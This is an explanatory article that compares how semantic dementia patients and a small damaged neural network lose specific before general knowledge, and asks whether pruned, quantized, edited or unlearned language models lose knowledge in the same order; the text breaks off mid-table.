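# Do language models lose specific knowledge before general knowledge when they are damaged or edited?

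## What specific and general knowledge mean, and how a network can be damaged

Semantic dementia is a progressive brain disease in which people lose their knowledge of what things and words mean. The front of the temporal lobes wastes away, while grammar, attention and memory for recent events remain comparatively intact. *Semantic Cognition*, by McClelland, Rogers and colleagues, reproduces the answers of one patient, JL, who named the same set of bird drawings three times over eighteen months. He called the swan a swan in September 1991, a bird in March 1992 and an animal in March 1993. All three answers are true, but each is less specific than the one before. His answers did not always become steadily more general. He called the eagle a duck, then a bird, then a horse.

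A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers damage these networks on purpose when they remove weights to make a model cheaper to run, overwrite an outdated fact, or try to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Do the damaged models lose knowledge in JL's order, swan before bird and bird before animal? The answer matters most for removing dangerous knowledge, because the developer wants to remove one specific thing and keep the general knowledge around it. "Knowledge" here means only that the model gives the right answer when tested.

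The trouble is that "specific" has at least five meanings, and an experiment on one of them may show nothing about the others.

### Five meanings of "specific"

JL's answers move up a taxonomy, from specific categories to more general ones. Psychologists distinguish a subordinate level (swan, robin), a basic level (bird) and a superordinate level (animal), and knowledge is specific in this sense when it belongs to a low level. As Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, healthy adults categorise a picture faster and more accurately as "bird" than as "animal", but patients with semantic dementia show the reverse.

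Features can be specific too. A tiger's stripes are distinctive because they separate it from similar animals, while its fur is a feature shared by many animals. A person could lose knowledge of a distinctive feature but keep the name, for example by still calling a camel a camel but drawing it without a hump.

People also call knowledge specific when it is rare. Cheddar and brie sit at the same level of the taxonomy, but cheddar is more familiar in Britain, meaning that people there come across it or its name more often. Landin-Romero, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *An update on semantic dementia*, describe how patients with the disease lose the meaning of words like "violin" and "caterpillar" before that of more common words. For a language model, familiarity is how often an answer occurs in the training text. Developers seldom disclose that text, so Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language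 model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, instead counted answers in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens.

Exactness is a separate distinction. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked when the Azores were discovered and answered "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterwards. The second answer is less exact but doesn't contradict the first, although the scoring counts it as wrong.

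Finally, knowledge can be specific because its subject is narrow, as virology is within biology. People who talk about removing a dangerous capability usually mean this kind of knowledge. This meaning is only loosely related to the others, since virology includes both very general statements (viruses reproduce inside cells) and exact figures that hardly anyone has written down.

Typicality, which is easy to confuse with familiarity, is how closely an item resembles the rest of its category. Unlike a robin, a penguin is not a typical bird, no matter how many penguins a child has seen in picture books.

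In natural data these properties mostly come together. Rogers and colleagues note that atypical things tend to be less familiar, and names low in the taxonomy are generally rarer and require a person to tell an item from close neighbours. Lower names are rarer partly because people can use a general name like "tree" for any oak, pine or birch, so it picks up uses from all of them. *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (2007) reports that in a Russian frequency dictionary, the frequency of "tree" was within about 20% of the summed frequencies of the individual tree names.

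General words are not always more common than specific ones, though. *More than just Frequency?* (2021) took pairs of general and specific words from WordNet, a database of word relations, sorted them by the difference in frequency and divided the list into ten equal groups. The general word was always more common in the first seven groups. Exceptions began in the eighth, and in the last two the specific word was usually more common. One likely reason is that very general words are too abstract for everyday use. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022), which deals with verbs and other predicates, assumes that usage is highest at a basic level and falls as words become more general or more specific.

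If a damaged model still produces "animal" but no longer produces "robin", the reason could be that "robin" is more specific, that it is rarer, or that more similar birds compete with it as answers. Separating these explanations requires matched items. Rogers and colleagues built a set for patients with 22 pairs at the same taxonomic level but of different familiarity, such as lion and panther, and 16 triplets of equal familiarity but different typicality.

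### How a network holds knowledge

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. An input activates some units, activity passes through the connections from layer to layer, and the pattern of activity in the last layer is the answer. Each training example changes a great many weights slightly, so a fact such as "robins have red breasts" is spread across many weights, which also serve thousands of other facts. After training, things that share many properties produce similar patterns of activity inside the network, so the pattern for a robin is close to the pattern for a canary.

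This gives a reason to expect JL's order, as McClelland and colleagues explain. To produce "red breast", the network must reproduce the robin's pattern almost exactly, because the patterns next to it belong to birds without red breasts. If damage shifts the robin's pattern towards the canary's, the network can still produce "has wings", because canaries have wings too. It can produce "has eyes" even if the pattern shifts towards those of mammals. Frequency also matters, because common things take up a larger region of the space of patterns. If a rare thing's pattern is disturbed, it is likely to end up in the region of a common neighbour, which would explain JL's eagle turning into a duck.

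The argument is about networks in general, and whether it holds for language models needs to be tested by experiment. Language models have billions of weights in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position. Factual knowledge is stored mainly in the feed-forward parts, according to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026). Storage is therefore spread out but uneven, which leaves some room for methods that target a single fact.

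### What each intervention does to the weights

The crudest way to damage a network is at random. Researchers imitate semantic dementia in small networks by randomly deleting a growing share of the connections. Wang and Bagci damaged language models in four ways. They added random noise to every weight matrix in proportion to the spread of its values, set a random fraction of weights to zero, turned off a random fraction of the units in the feed-forward parts, or removed whole layers, except the first and last.

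Pruning also sets weights to zero, or removes whole parts of the model, but the aim is to remove those that matter least. The method Wanda runs a sample of ordinary text through the model, multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the activity reaching it, and zeroes the weights with the lowest products in each row of the matrix. SparseGPT works through the matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Wang and Bagci found that removing half the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model with Wanda raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 30%, while removing the smallest weights instead raised it more than a hundredfold.

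Unlike pruning, which sets many weights to zero, quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, which slightly changes nearly all of them. A model normally uses 16 bits for each weight. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, and with 2 bits only four, multiplied by a scale that it shares with neighbouring weights. GPTQ, a common method, rounds the weights column by column and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to offset the error.

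Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact. Editors write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Rome, "is located in", Italy, and try to replace the object. One family of methods, locate-then-edit, first finds where in the model a fact has its effect and then alters the weights there. It treats a feed-forward weight matrix *W* as a kind of lookup table. The subject gives rise to a vector *k*, the key, and multiplying it by the matrix gives *Wk* = *v*, a vector that encodes the attribute. To get a new attribute *v\**, the editor needs a change Δ such that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v\**. The smallest change that works is

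Δ = (*v\** − *v*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

The edit also changes the output for a different subject, with key *k′*, by (*v\** − *v*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k′* / *k*ᵀ*k*, which is zero only when the two keys are at right angles. The more a subject's key resembles the edited one, the more its output changes. Practical methods therefore add a term that penalises changes to unrelated knowledge, and they have to balance preserving that knowledge against making the edit.

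*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists four tests for an edit: only the target fact changes, the change stays within a small set of weights, the new fact holds across rephrasings, and the model as a whole gets no worse. The first is usually called "specificity", which refers to how narrow the edit's effects are, not to how specific the knowledge is.

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining the model from scratch without the data achieves this exactly, but it is far too expensive for a large model, as *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) explains. Approximate methods continue training the existing model. A typical method reverses training on a forget set, so that the model gets worse at those examples, and adds a term that keeps its performance steady on a retain set. The weights can change in any way that serves these two aims, so the retain set largely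 determines what the model forgets, as Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. In principle, the retain set should cover every fact outside the target, but no one can list them all.

Noise, pruning and quantization do not target particular knowledge, so what disappears first is evidence about the network itself. In editing and unlearning, someone chooses what to remove or change, so the main questions are whether the target is really gone and how much of the surrounding knowledge was lost with it.

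### Two traps in measuring the loss

General questions are often easier to guess. Take a two-option test ("Is a robin an animal or a vehicle?") on which a damaged model falls from 90% to 70%. Guessing alone would score 50%. The model started 40 points above guessing and finished 20 points above it, so it has lost half of its ability. Wang and Bagci write the correction as

*c* = (*a* − κ) / (*a*₀ − κ),

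where *a* is accuracy after the damage, *a*₀ is accuracy before it and κ is the chance score. Now compare an open question about a particular bird, on which guessing earns nothing and accuracy falls from 60% to 35%. In raw points the specific question has suffered more, 25 against 20. After correction it has lost 42% of its ability and the general question 50%, so the order reverses. This happens in practice. Of 13 published rankings of fragility that Wang and Bagci could recompute, nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format.

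Two questions can differ in difficulty even after their scores are corrected for chance. It is easier to rule out "vehicle" when the answer is "animal" than to rule out "sparrow" when the answer is "robin". The answer margin measures this difference as the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one in the undamaged model. If a question has a wide margin, the model can take a good deal of damage before its score on that question changes. General questions will often have wide margins simply because their wrong options are so far from the correct answer.

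Test scores can also mislead because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. *ShortOPD* (2026) reports two pruned models that averaged 51% and 69% on multiple-choice tests but only 17% and 16% on tasks where they had to write the answer. Guessing explains some of that gap. Three of the four multiple-choice tests normally offer four options and one offers two, so chance is about 31%. On a scale where guessing is zero and a perfect score is 100, the two models score roughly 29 and 56. After this correction, the first model does only fairly modestly better at choosing answers than at writing them, while the second still does much better. The multiple-choice and written averages also come from different tasks, so even the corrected gap partly reflects what the questions ask as well as how they are answered. Wen and colleagues avoid this by asking each question in both forms and keeping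 only those that the intact model answered correctly both ways.

Studies of specific and general knowledge can easily fall into both traps at once, by asking for a name at the specific level and a choice between options at the general level. The picture-sorting test that Rogers and colleagues gave their patients avoids this. In one session the patients sorted pictures into animals, plants and manmade objects. In another they sorted the animals into land, water and air creatures, with similar three-way splits for the plants and the objects. Both sessions used the same pictures, neither required patients to produce a word, and a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right at either level.

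## Patients with semantic dementia

The idea that specific knowledge is lost first comes from the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's 1975 description of three patients with degenerative brain disease. The patients could often tell what general kind of thing something was, but knew little else about it. Researchers recognised their illness as a distinct disease, semantic dementia, about fourteen years later.

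Warrington explained the pattern with Quillian's computer model of memory, in which concepts form a tree. Facts about all animals are stored near the top with "animal", facts about all birds lower down with "bird", and facts about robins at the bottom with "robin". She suggested that children build their knowledge from the top down and that the disease destroys it from the bottom up. The model fits her patients less well if the disease breaks links at random. A robin's red breast is stored right next to "robin", while its general properties are two steps away, so random breaks should cut the robin off from its general properties more often than from its specific ones.

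### Two patients followed over time

*Charting the progression in semantic dementia* (Hodges, Graham and Patterson, 1995) followed a patient, JL, for two years. At the start he could list just enough animals and household items to score within the normal range, but hardly any musical instruments or breeds of dog. Healthy people also find narrow categories slightly harder, but JL's gap was far wider. In a 2015 study by Rogers and colleagues, healthy people listed an average of 15.4 members of general categories such as vehicles in one minute, and 13.6 members of narrower ones such as boats. The patients with semantic dementia in that study also fell further below the healthy scores on narrow categories than on general ones.

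JL tried to name the same 260 line drawings in four sessions. In the early sessions, when he could not find a name, he often described the thing or named something similar. Over time he did this less, and gave more very general names and more names from the wrong category. In the first session, none of his wrong-category errors confused a living thing with a manmade one. By the fourth, almost half did, which suggests that he was losing general knowledge too, but later than specific knowledge. McClelland and colleagues reproduce his answers for nine bird drawings. In March 1993 he called four of the birds "animal", three "dog" or "horse", one "part of animal", and the peacock a vehicle.

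JL's case involves several meanings of "specific". At one stage he called every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse. "Horse" is no more general than "camel", so taxonomic level cannot explain why he kept one and lost the other. Horses are more familiar and more typical than camels. When sorting pictures, he could still separate living things from manmade objects long after he had started to fail at sorting animals by size, ferocity or whether they were foreign. But ferocity is a feature of an animal, not a lower level of the taxonomy.

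A second patient, VZ, allows a cleaner comparison because her general and specific answers concern the same picture. Mondini, Borgo and colleagues (2006), in *Progressive knowledge loss*, asked her to name 60 pictures. She named 21, and did better on objects than on living things. She volunteered the category ("it's some kind of fruit") for 80% of the pictures she could not name. A year later she named 16. After another year she could not name any animal, fruit or vegetable in a new, simpler set, though she often said what an object was for, such as "to write with" for a pencil. JL also described manmade things by their use, until he could no longer do so.

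Naming tests, however, would miss a patient who had kept specific names but lost general ones. When a patient says "giraffe", the examiner marks the answer correct without asking whether a giraffe is an animal. To find such a patient, researchers have to test both levels separately.

### Better at "animal" than at "bird"

Healthy people do not find general questions easier than specific ones, so a difference in difficulty probably does not explain why patients with semantic dementia do better on the general ones.

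Rogers, Watling and colleagues (2005), in *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, showed people a word for one second and then a picture, and asked whether the two matched. The word was specific ("kingfisher"), basic-level ("bird") or general ("animal"). Healthy people were fastest and most accurate with basic-level words, and did about equally well with the other two types. Nine patients with semantic dementia took the same test without time pressure. Their scores used *d′*, which measures how well someone tells matches from mismatches, regardless of any bias towards answering "yes". The two mildest patients still did best with basic-level words, but the six most severe cases did reliably better with general words than with basic-level ones. As a group, the patients showed no impairment at the general level.

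Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, reported the same reversal in a journal article. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, say the study included four severely affected patients. These groups are small, but the reversal is hard to explain as ordinary difficulty made worse by illness, because "bird" started out as the easier question and became the harder one.

A specific name such as "robin" might be harder for everyone than a general one such as "animal". Rogers, Hocking and colleagues (2006), in *Anterior temporal cortex and semantic memory*, therefore chose 48 photographs of animals and vehicles for which healthy men were equally fast and accurate at the most general and the most specific level. Patients still had their worst deficit with specific names. In brain scans of twelve healthy men doing the task, specific categorisation activated the outer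 front part of both temporal lobes more than general categorisation did. This was also the area that had wasted most in a group of six patients.

The levels still differed in their mismatching pictures, which showed a vehicle when the word was "animal" and another breed of dog when it was "Labrador". A patient with only a rough idea of what the picture shows can reject a boat but not a poodle. Equal scores in healthy people do not rule out this problem, because they may be slow with "animal" for an unrelated reason, such as hardly anyone using the word for a dog in a photograph.

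Rogers and Patterson also produced the reversal in healthy people by rushing them. In the 2005 version of the experiment, participants heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to answer exactly on the last one. The time between the picture and the last beep was either their usual response time for basic-level words, or 250 or 400 milliseconds less. With less time, the advantage of "bird" over "animal" disappeared, and at the shortest interval participants did better with "animal".

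These people had not lost any knowledge. Having to answer before they had fully recognised the picture was enough to put "animal" ahead of "bird", as in severe dementia. Rogers and Patterson had predicted this from a network model in which a thing's general category becomes active before its more specific ones. Close and Pothos reach the same reversals without a network, using a theory that scores a way of grouping things by how much it shortens a description of their similarities. The reversal therefore does not show which account of memory is right.

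### Separating familiarity, typicality and specificity

None of these experiments separates how specific a name is from how rare it is. "Kingfisher", for example, is both more specific and rarer than "bird". The 2015 battery by Rogers and colleagues addresses this problem by using pairs matched for taxonomic level and triplets matched for familiarity. Its 86 items include animals, plants, foods, tools and vehicles, and at least three quarters of healthy people agreed on the name of each one.

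The study compared fifteen patients with semantic dementia, ten patients with impaired understanding after a left-hemisphere stroke, and twelve healthy people. The dementia patients ranged from very mild to very severe. On a standard test of matching words to pictures, the best got 63 of 64 items right and the worst got 11, while guessing would get about six. Only ten of the fifteen did the naming task, because the researchers stopped giving it to severely impaired patients after one could not do it.

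In the naming task, patients who gave a correct but too general answer, such as "bird" for a robin, got a second chance: "Do you know what kind it is?" In the matching task, the patient heard a word such as "cheetah" and had to find the right picture among seven. The word and the target stayed the same, but the six distractors could be other cats, other mammals, other animals or things that were not animals at all. The patients with semantic dementia gave these results:

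| Task | What made it more specific | Did specificity matter? | Did familiarity matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming | A specific name instead of a basic-level one | Yes, but the specific names were also rarer | Yes |
| Sorting | Finer groups for the same pictures | Yes | No |
| Word–picture matching | Distractors more similar to the target | Yes | Yes |

Naming tests cannot isolate the effect of specificity, because specific names are also rarer than basic-level ones, have more close competitors and are not the names that first come to mind. Sorting avoids most of these problems, because the pictures stay the same and patients don't have to name them. A picture of a panther is equally familiar, typical and hard to make out whether the patient has to put it with the animals or with the land creatures, so its familiarity cannot explain worse performance with the finer groups. Practice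 cannot explain it either, since everyone did the general sort first and any practice would have helped with the finer one.

The finer groups are still fairly broad. A patient can put a robin with the air creatures without knowing that it is a robin, or even a bird. The sorting task thus compares a very general distinction with a moderately general one, and the animal groups follow habitat more than taxonomy. The finer groups are also more alike, since land creatures resemble water creatures more than animals resemble tools. Rogers and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw, because they expect specific distinctions to be fragile due to this similarity. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of a category's specificity from the effect of its similarity to the alternatives.

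In the finer sort, patients with semantic dementia were impaired mainly on atypical items. After the researchers removed six items on which healthy people disagreed, including the penguin and the bat, patients sorted 91% of the highly and moderately typical items correctly but only 64% of the atypical ones, compared with 98% for healthy people. Allowing for a one-in-three chance of guessing right, the patients had kept nearly nine tenths of their ability on the more typical items and slightly less than half on the atypical ones. Someone with only a rough idea of a horse can still tell that it lives on land. But a jellyfish has no eyes, fins or tail, so someone with only a rough idea of it cannot easily tell that it lives in water, and might even think it is a plant.

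Typicality had a similar effect on naming. Healthy people were better at naming atypical things, which stand out, while patients with dementia were better at naming typical ones. In the matching task, typicality helped the patients when the distractors were distant but not when they were close, because close distractors belong to the same category as the target.

To explain why familiarity mattered in naming but not in sorting, Rogers and colleagues argue that experience with a thing mainly teaches people to distinguish it from its close neighbours. Someone who has met many dogs knows how a dog differs from a wolf, a fox or a coyote. This helps a great deal in naming a dog, but not in sorting it with the land animals, since wolves, foxes and coyotes belong there too. On this view, knowledge of less familiar things is fragile only when a question requires fine distinctions.

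A simpler explanation for the familiarity effect could be that the words "panther" and "brie" are rare, rather than that patients have a hazier idea of panthers and brie. Naming and matching both depend on the thing's own name, while sorting does not. Comparing the size of the effect with similar and dissimilar distractors would help to decide between these explanations. If familiarity matters because it helps patients distinguish similar things, it should matter much less when the distractors for "panther" are tools and vehicles. If the word itself is the problem, patients should struggle with those distractors too.

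### Stroke patients and the giraffe

General knowledge is not safer than specific knowledge under every kind of brain damage. *Contrasting patterns of comprehension for superordinate, basic-level, and subordinate names* (Crutch and Warrington, 2008) compared three patients with semantic dementia and four with left-hemisphere strokes. The patients heard a word and pointed to the matching picture. The word named either the item, such as "goose" or "shark", or its class, such as "bird" or "fish". The dementia patients did significantly better with the class names, while the stroke patients did worse with them in every version of the task.

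A second experiment tested the next level down, comparing basic-level words like "dog" and "bird" with more specific words like "Dalmatian" and "sparrow". Again the stroke patients understood the more general words less accurately. Healthy people do best with basic-level words, so the patients' pattern is not just normal performance with more errors.

*Naming a giraffe but not an animal*, by Forde and Humphreys, describes a patient with impaired knowledge of meaning who could give things their basic-level names, such as "giraffe", but not their superordinate names, such as "animal". A single case cannot show how common this pattern is, and the patient may still have known that giraffes are animals without being able to produce the word. Even so, the case rules out the theory that people reach "giraffe" by going through "animal". The dementia patients rule out the opposite theory, that people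 recognise something as a bird first and only then work out that it is an animal.

The ten stroke patients in the 2015 study also sorted pictures into general groups better than into finer ones, although the gap was smaller than in the dementia patients. In word–picture matching, distant distractors helped them even more than they helped the dementia patients. So patients with the same broad diagnosis can lose either specific or general knowledge first. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. In the sorting task, the three printed group names lay on the table and the examiner read them out on every trial, whereas Crutch and Warrington's patients had to understand a spoken general word and find the picture that fitted it. The groups were also small, and the location of damage varies much more among stroke patients than among patients with semantic dementia.

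*The Role of Feature Sharedness in the Hierarchical Organization of Semantic Knowledge* (Marques, 2013) offers a hypothesis under which either specific or general knowledge could be lost first. More animals have legs than birds have wings, because there are more animals. Knowledge supported by many examples should survive the loss of some of them, which would help preserve general concepts in dementia. But nearly all birds have wings, while many animals have no legs. Members of a general category have proportionally less in common, so treating them as one group takes more mental effort. Damage to the systems that direct this effort would then impair general concepts more than specific ones. This short theoretical paper compares the hypothesis with existing data and reports no new experiment.

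### Lost knowledge and knowledge out of reach

Both explanations assume that dementia and stroke damage different things. Neuropsychologists distinguish a storage deficit, in which knowledge has degraded, from an access deficit, in which the knowledge remains but the person cannot reliably retrieve it. Since nobody can inspect the knowledge directly, they infer which deficit a patient has from the pattern of failures.

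Suppose a patient cannot say what a zebra is. If the knowledge is gone, the patient should fail again next week, and should also fail when shown a picture instead of the word. Hints should not help much. If the knowledge remains but the patient cannot always reach it, the patient may succeed on another day or in another task, and the first sound of the word may be enough to bring it back. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (1984) describes knowledge after degraded storage as stable but impoverished: the patient can identify a limited set of things and knows at best the general category of the rest.

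In *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006) gave ten patients with semantic dementia and ten with stroke aphasia the same tests, which asked about the same 64 things in several ways. The two groups had similar overall scores, but the dementia patients tended to fail on the same items each time and did much better with familiar ones. The stroke patients were inconsistent when the tasks called for different kinds of thinking about the same thing, and familiarity made no difference to their scores. Hearing the first sound of a name helped the stroke patients name things considerably better.

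Stroke patients sometimes answered with an associated word, such as "nuts" for a squirrel, but the dementia patients did not. A patient who says "nuts" has evidently kept quite specific knowledge about squirrels but fails to use it properly. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph conclude that stroke had damaged the patients' control over their knowledge, while dementia had damaged the knowledge itself.

A test of familiarity at one taxonomic level cannot diagnose an access deficit by itself. In the 64-item test, the stroke patients named about a third of the pictures correctly whether the things were familiar or not. But when the same patients had to produce specific names in the 2015 study, familiarity mattered about as much for them as for the dementia patients. Rogers and colleagues suggest that common basic-level words have more meanings ("bird" is also British slang for a woman), and that the control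 needed to sort out these meanings cancels the benefit of familiarity. Specific names such as "panther" have fewer meanings, so familiarity still helps.

The dementia patients may also have some trouble accessing knowledge. Takahashi, Meguro and colleagues (2014), in *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory*, studied three patients with semantic dementia and six with Alzheimer's disease. They first identified items that a patient could match correctly both from photograph to word and from word to photograph. They then showed photographs for 300 or 20 milliseconds. The dementia patients named far fewer at 20 milliseconds, which the researchers took as evidence that access was impaired even where the knowledge had survived.

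The results support this only weakly. When the display was shortened from 300 to 20 milliseconds, the three semantic dementia patients' scores fell by 10, 40 and 50 percentage points, an average of 33. The Alzheimer's group's average fell by 36 points. The patient whose score fell by only 10 points had scored 30% at the longer time, so her score had little room to fall. Without her the average drop is 45 points, but that comes from only two people. Takahashi and colleagues also acknowledge that the shorter display may just have made the test harder.

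Rogers and colleagues point out that storage and access are harder to distinguish in a network. A computer can keep a file intact when the program that opens it fails, but in a network the same connections hold the knowledge and produce the answer. Rogers and colleagues still think it useful to separate damage to the representations from damage to the systems that control their use, and the contrast between consistent and inconsistent failure is good evidence for this distinction. The same signs can be used to test a language model after unlearning. If a rephrased question or a hint brings the answer back, the model still had the knowledge.

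### Better preserved, or easier to test?

Most of these tests use pictures, and a picture shows a lot of general information. People can see that an unfamiliar deep-sea creature is an animal even if they have never heard of it. JL's impairment was not visual, so he may have separated living things from manmade ones partly by how they looked. He lost knowledge of ferocity and foreignness earlier, and these are not visible in the same way. To that extent, the tests measure what patients can work out from the pictures as well as what they remember.

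But appearance cannot explain all the evidence. In the word–picture matching task, the sound of "cheetah" does not suggest an animal, so a patient who finds the cheetah among tools and vehicles but not among other cats must still connect the word with animals in general. In a drawing task, a patient known as DC could accurately copy a picture of a swan while looking at it, but drew the swan with four legs when asked to draw it again ten seconds after the picture was removed. The extra legs were not in the picture, so they must have come from what DC still knew about animals.

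General knowledge therefore survives longer in semantic dementia, at least for categories of concrete things. A less precise answer is enough for a general question, as in McClelland and colleagues' argument about networks, so this longer survival doesn't mean that the brain keeps general knowledge in a safer place. The difference in precision would also explain why healthy people in a hurry behave like the patients, and why patients could put typical things into finer groups almost as well as healthy people could. Taxonomic level is only a rough guide to what will survive, because survival depends on how precise the answer has to be.

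This predicts that a language model will lose "robin" before "animal" when damage blurs its representations and the wrong options for "robin" are other birds. If the two questions have equally wide answer margins, most of that difference should disappear. A model that has intact representations but trouble selecting the right one need not fail in that order.

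## A small semantic network damaged to imitate semantic dementia

If the survival of knowledge depends on how precise an answer has to be, an artificial network that represents similar things by similar patterns should lose knowledge in much the same order as the patients. Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) tested this idea in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*. They trained a small network on 48 simplified objects, cut a growing share of its connections and gave it versions of the tests that patients take. Naming and sorting measure the effect of taxonomic level, matching measures the effect of how similar the wrong answers are to the right one, and drawing compares the loss of distinctive and shared features.

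### The network and its training

Each visual unit in the network stands for a visible property, such as having limbs or being round. Each verbal unit stands for something people say about a thing, such as its name, "can fly" or "lives in Africa". Visual and verbal units connect only through a layer of semantic units, which also connect to each other. The semantic units have no preassigned meanings, and their patterns of activity emerge from training. Guest and Cooper (2012) later rebuilt the network for *Semantic cognition: A re-examination of the recurrent network "hub" model*. They list 64 visual units, 40 names, 111 other verbal units and 64 semantic units, which form the "hub" in the title.

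The objects are eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. To make them realistic, Rogers and colleagues used 20 people's descriptions of 62 things, which listed 618 different properties in all, and eight people's drawings of 64 things. Animals shared many properties with each other and divided clearly into birds and land animals, while artefacts had few properties in common. Fruits formed a group of their own in the descriptions but resembled artefacts in the drawings.

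The network's objects copy this structure but not the actual properties. The researchers wrote a template for each category and randomly generated objects from it. A property typical of the category had an 80% chance of being on, and an idiosyncratic one had a 20% chance. A property typical of all animals is therefore on for about 13 of the 16 birds and mammals, and an idiosyncratic one for about three.

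Each object has only one name, at the level people would normally use. Five of the birds are named "chicken", "raven", "swan", "ostrich" and "penguin", and the other three are all named "bird". Three of the mammals are likewise named "animal". When the input was the word "animal", each training trial used one of the 16 birds and mammals, picked at random, as the correct answer, so the network learned to respond with what most of them have in common.

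On each training trial, the researchers gave the network a picture, a description or a name, let activity circulate, and then removed the input. A little later, they compared the activity of the visual and verbal units with the correct values and adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 400 passes through the training set, each of these units was within 0.05 of its correct value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

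### A swan under growing damage

Training on similar things changes the weights in similar ways, so they end up with similar patterns in the semantic layer. The swan's pattern is close to the chicken's, less like the dog's, and much less like the hammer's.

When the intact network receives the picture of the swan, activity spreads to the semantic layer and then to the units for the name "swan" and the swan's other properties, which send activity back. Even after the picture is gone, the units for the swan's distinctive features, such as its long neck, help hold the semantic pattern in place. A pattern that sustains itself like this is an attractor, and activity that starts close to it tends to settle into it.

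If a tenth of the connections are missing and the swan's pattern is slightly wrong, the unit for "swan" may not respond, and the network then produces no name. This is because the unit has learned to respond only within a small region, since the chicken and the raven are close by and must not activate it. The units for the long neck may also fail to activate. Nothing in the visual and verbal layers then separates a swan from a chicken, so the feedback that used to hold the swan's pattern in place starts shifting it towards the chicken's, and the network may produce "chicken". It still produces "has wings" and "has eyes", which are true of both.

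With more damage, the network can no longer distinguish any of the birds, and their attractors merge into something like an average bird. In the intact network, the word "bird" leads to a similar pattern, so the damaged network may now answer "bird". If the birds then merge with the mammals, the most specific name left is "animal", and often the network produces no name at all. Birds can also take on features of mammals, so a drawing of the swan may have four legs.

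The swan is only an illustration, since the published results are averages over many objects and many random lesions. But it shows why damage both erases details and makes the network represent unusual things as more typical, which Rogers and colleagues describe as "overregularization" of knowledge.

### The network beside the patients

The researchers had data from 57 naming sessions with 15 patients, each using the same 48 drawings. They divided the sessions into four groups by accuracy and compared them with the network after cutting 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of its connections, averaging over 100 random lesions at each level. They chose these percentages to match the patients' accuracy, so only the mix of errors counts as evidence. In both the patients and the network, missing answers became much more common as damage grew, and overly general names became somewhat more common. Wrong names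 from the same domain, such as one animal's name for another, rose and then fell. Names from the wrong domain were rare throughout.

The drift account explains the rise and fall. A moderately distorted pattern can settle on a particular neighbour, but severe damage leaves no particular neighbours to settle on. The account also correctly predicts that patients give more wrong names for animals, which have many close neighbours, and more often fail to name artefacts, which have few.

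In the sorting test, patients divided the same things into living and manmade, and then into finer groups such as land animals, air creatures and water creatures. Both the patients and the network did better with the general groups at every level of severity. They also did better with pictures than with words. In the network, a picture activates many units that each give some clue to the kind of thing shown, while a word activates a single unit that gives none.

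Guessing accounts for part of the gap between general and finer sorting, because the scores are not corrected for chance. The general sort had two options, while the finer sort had three for the patients and five for the network. If the network had lost half its ability at both levels, it would score 75% on the general sort and 60% on the finer one.

Fruit provides a better test, because here the account predicts that specific knowledge will last longer. Fruits look rather like artefacts, so their patterns in the semantic layer lie closer to artefacts than to animals. Damage should make the network mistake a fruit for something manmade before it mistakes one for an animal. This happened in the network, and even more strongly in the patients. With pictures of fruit, the most impaired patients scored at or below chance on living versus manmade, but almost perfectly when the choice was between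 land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. (With written words the pattern was unclear, but there were only two or three sessions in each of the more severe groups.)

The patients lost "living" before "fruit", even though "living" is more general and applies to far more things, so neither generality nor frequency was enough to protect it. They seem to have kept "fruit" longer because artefacts, which fruit resembles, were not an option when they sorted living things into finer categories.

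In the matching test, two severely impaired patients heard a word such as "duck" and chose between two pictures. The wrong picture showed something closely related (a penguin), more distantly related (a goat) or unrelated (a trumpet). This is the best controlled of the four tests, because the word and the odds of guessing correctly stayed the same whichever wrong picture was shown. Both the patients and the network with 20% of its connections cut did worst with close alternatives and best with unrelated ones. Damage can therefore leave enough of a word's meaning to tell a duck from a trumpet but not from a penguin.

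For the drawing test, three patients at early, middle and late stages drew 56 things, both from their names and from memory after looking at a picture and counting to 15. The researchers scored only features that all four healthy volunteers had drawn or that none of them had. The patients and the network almost never left out features shared across a whole domain, such as eyes. They left out features of a narrower category, such as wings, more often, and distinctive features most often. The features they wrongly added were most often widely shared ones and least often distinctive ones. The one clear mismatch was that the network left out more features from artefacts than from animals, but the patients did not. Rogers and colleagues suspect that they had given the artefacts too many distinctive features.

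### What happened when others rebuilt the network

Guest and Cooper wanted to extend the model to other disorders, so they first tried to reproduce it. They generated new objects from the published templates. The original article describes the learning method only as a variant of backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how each weight contributed to an error), and James McClelland, one of its authors, told them which variant. Their network learned its task and behaved normally on all four tests. They then cut between 10% and 90% of its connections, with 50 runs, and repeated three of the tests.

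| Result after damage | Patients | Original network | Rebuilt network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names from the wrong domain | Rare | Rare | The most common error with 10% to 70% of connections cut |
| Sorting pictures into general groups | Largely spared | Largely spared | Fell to chance |
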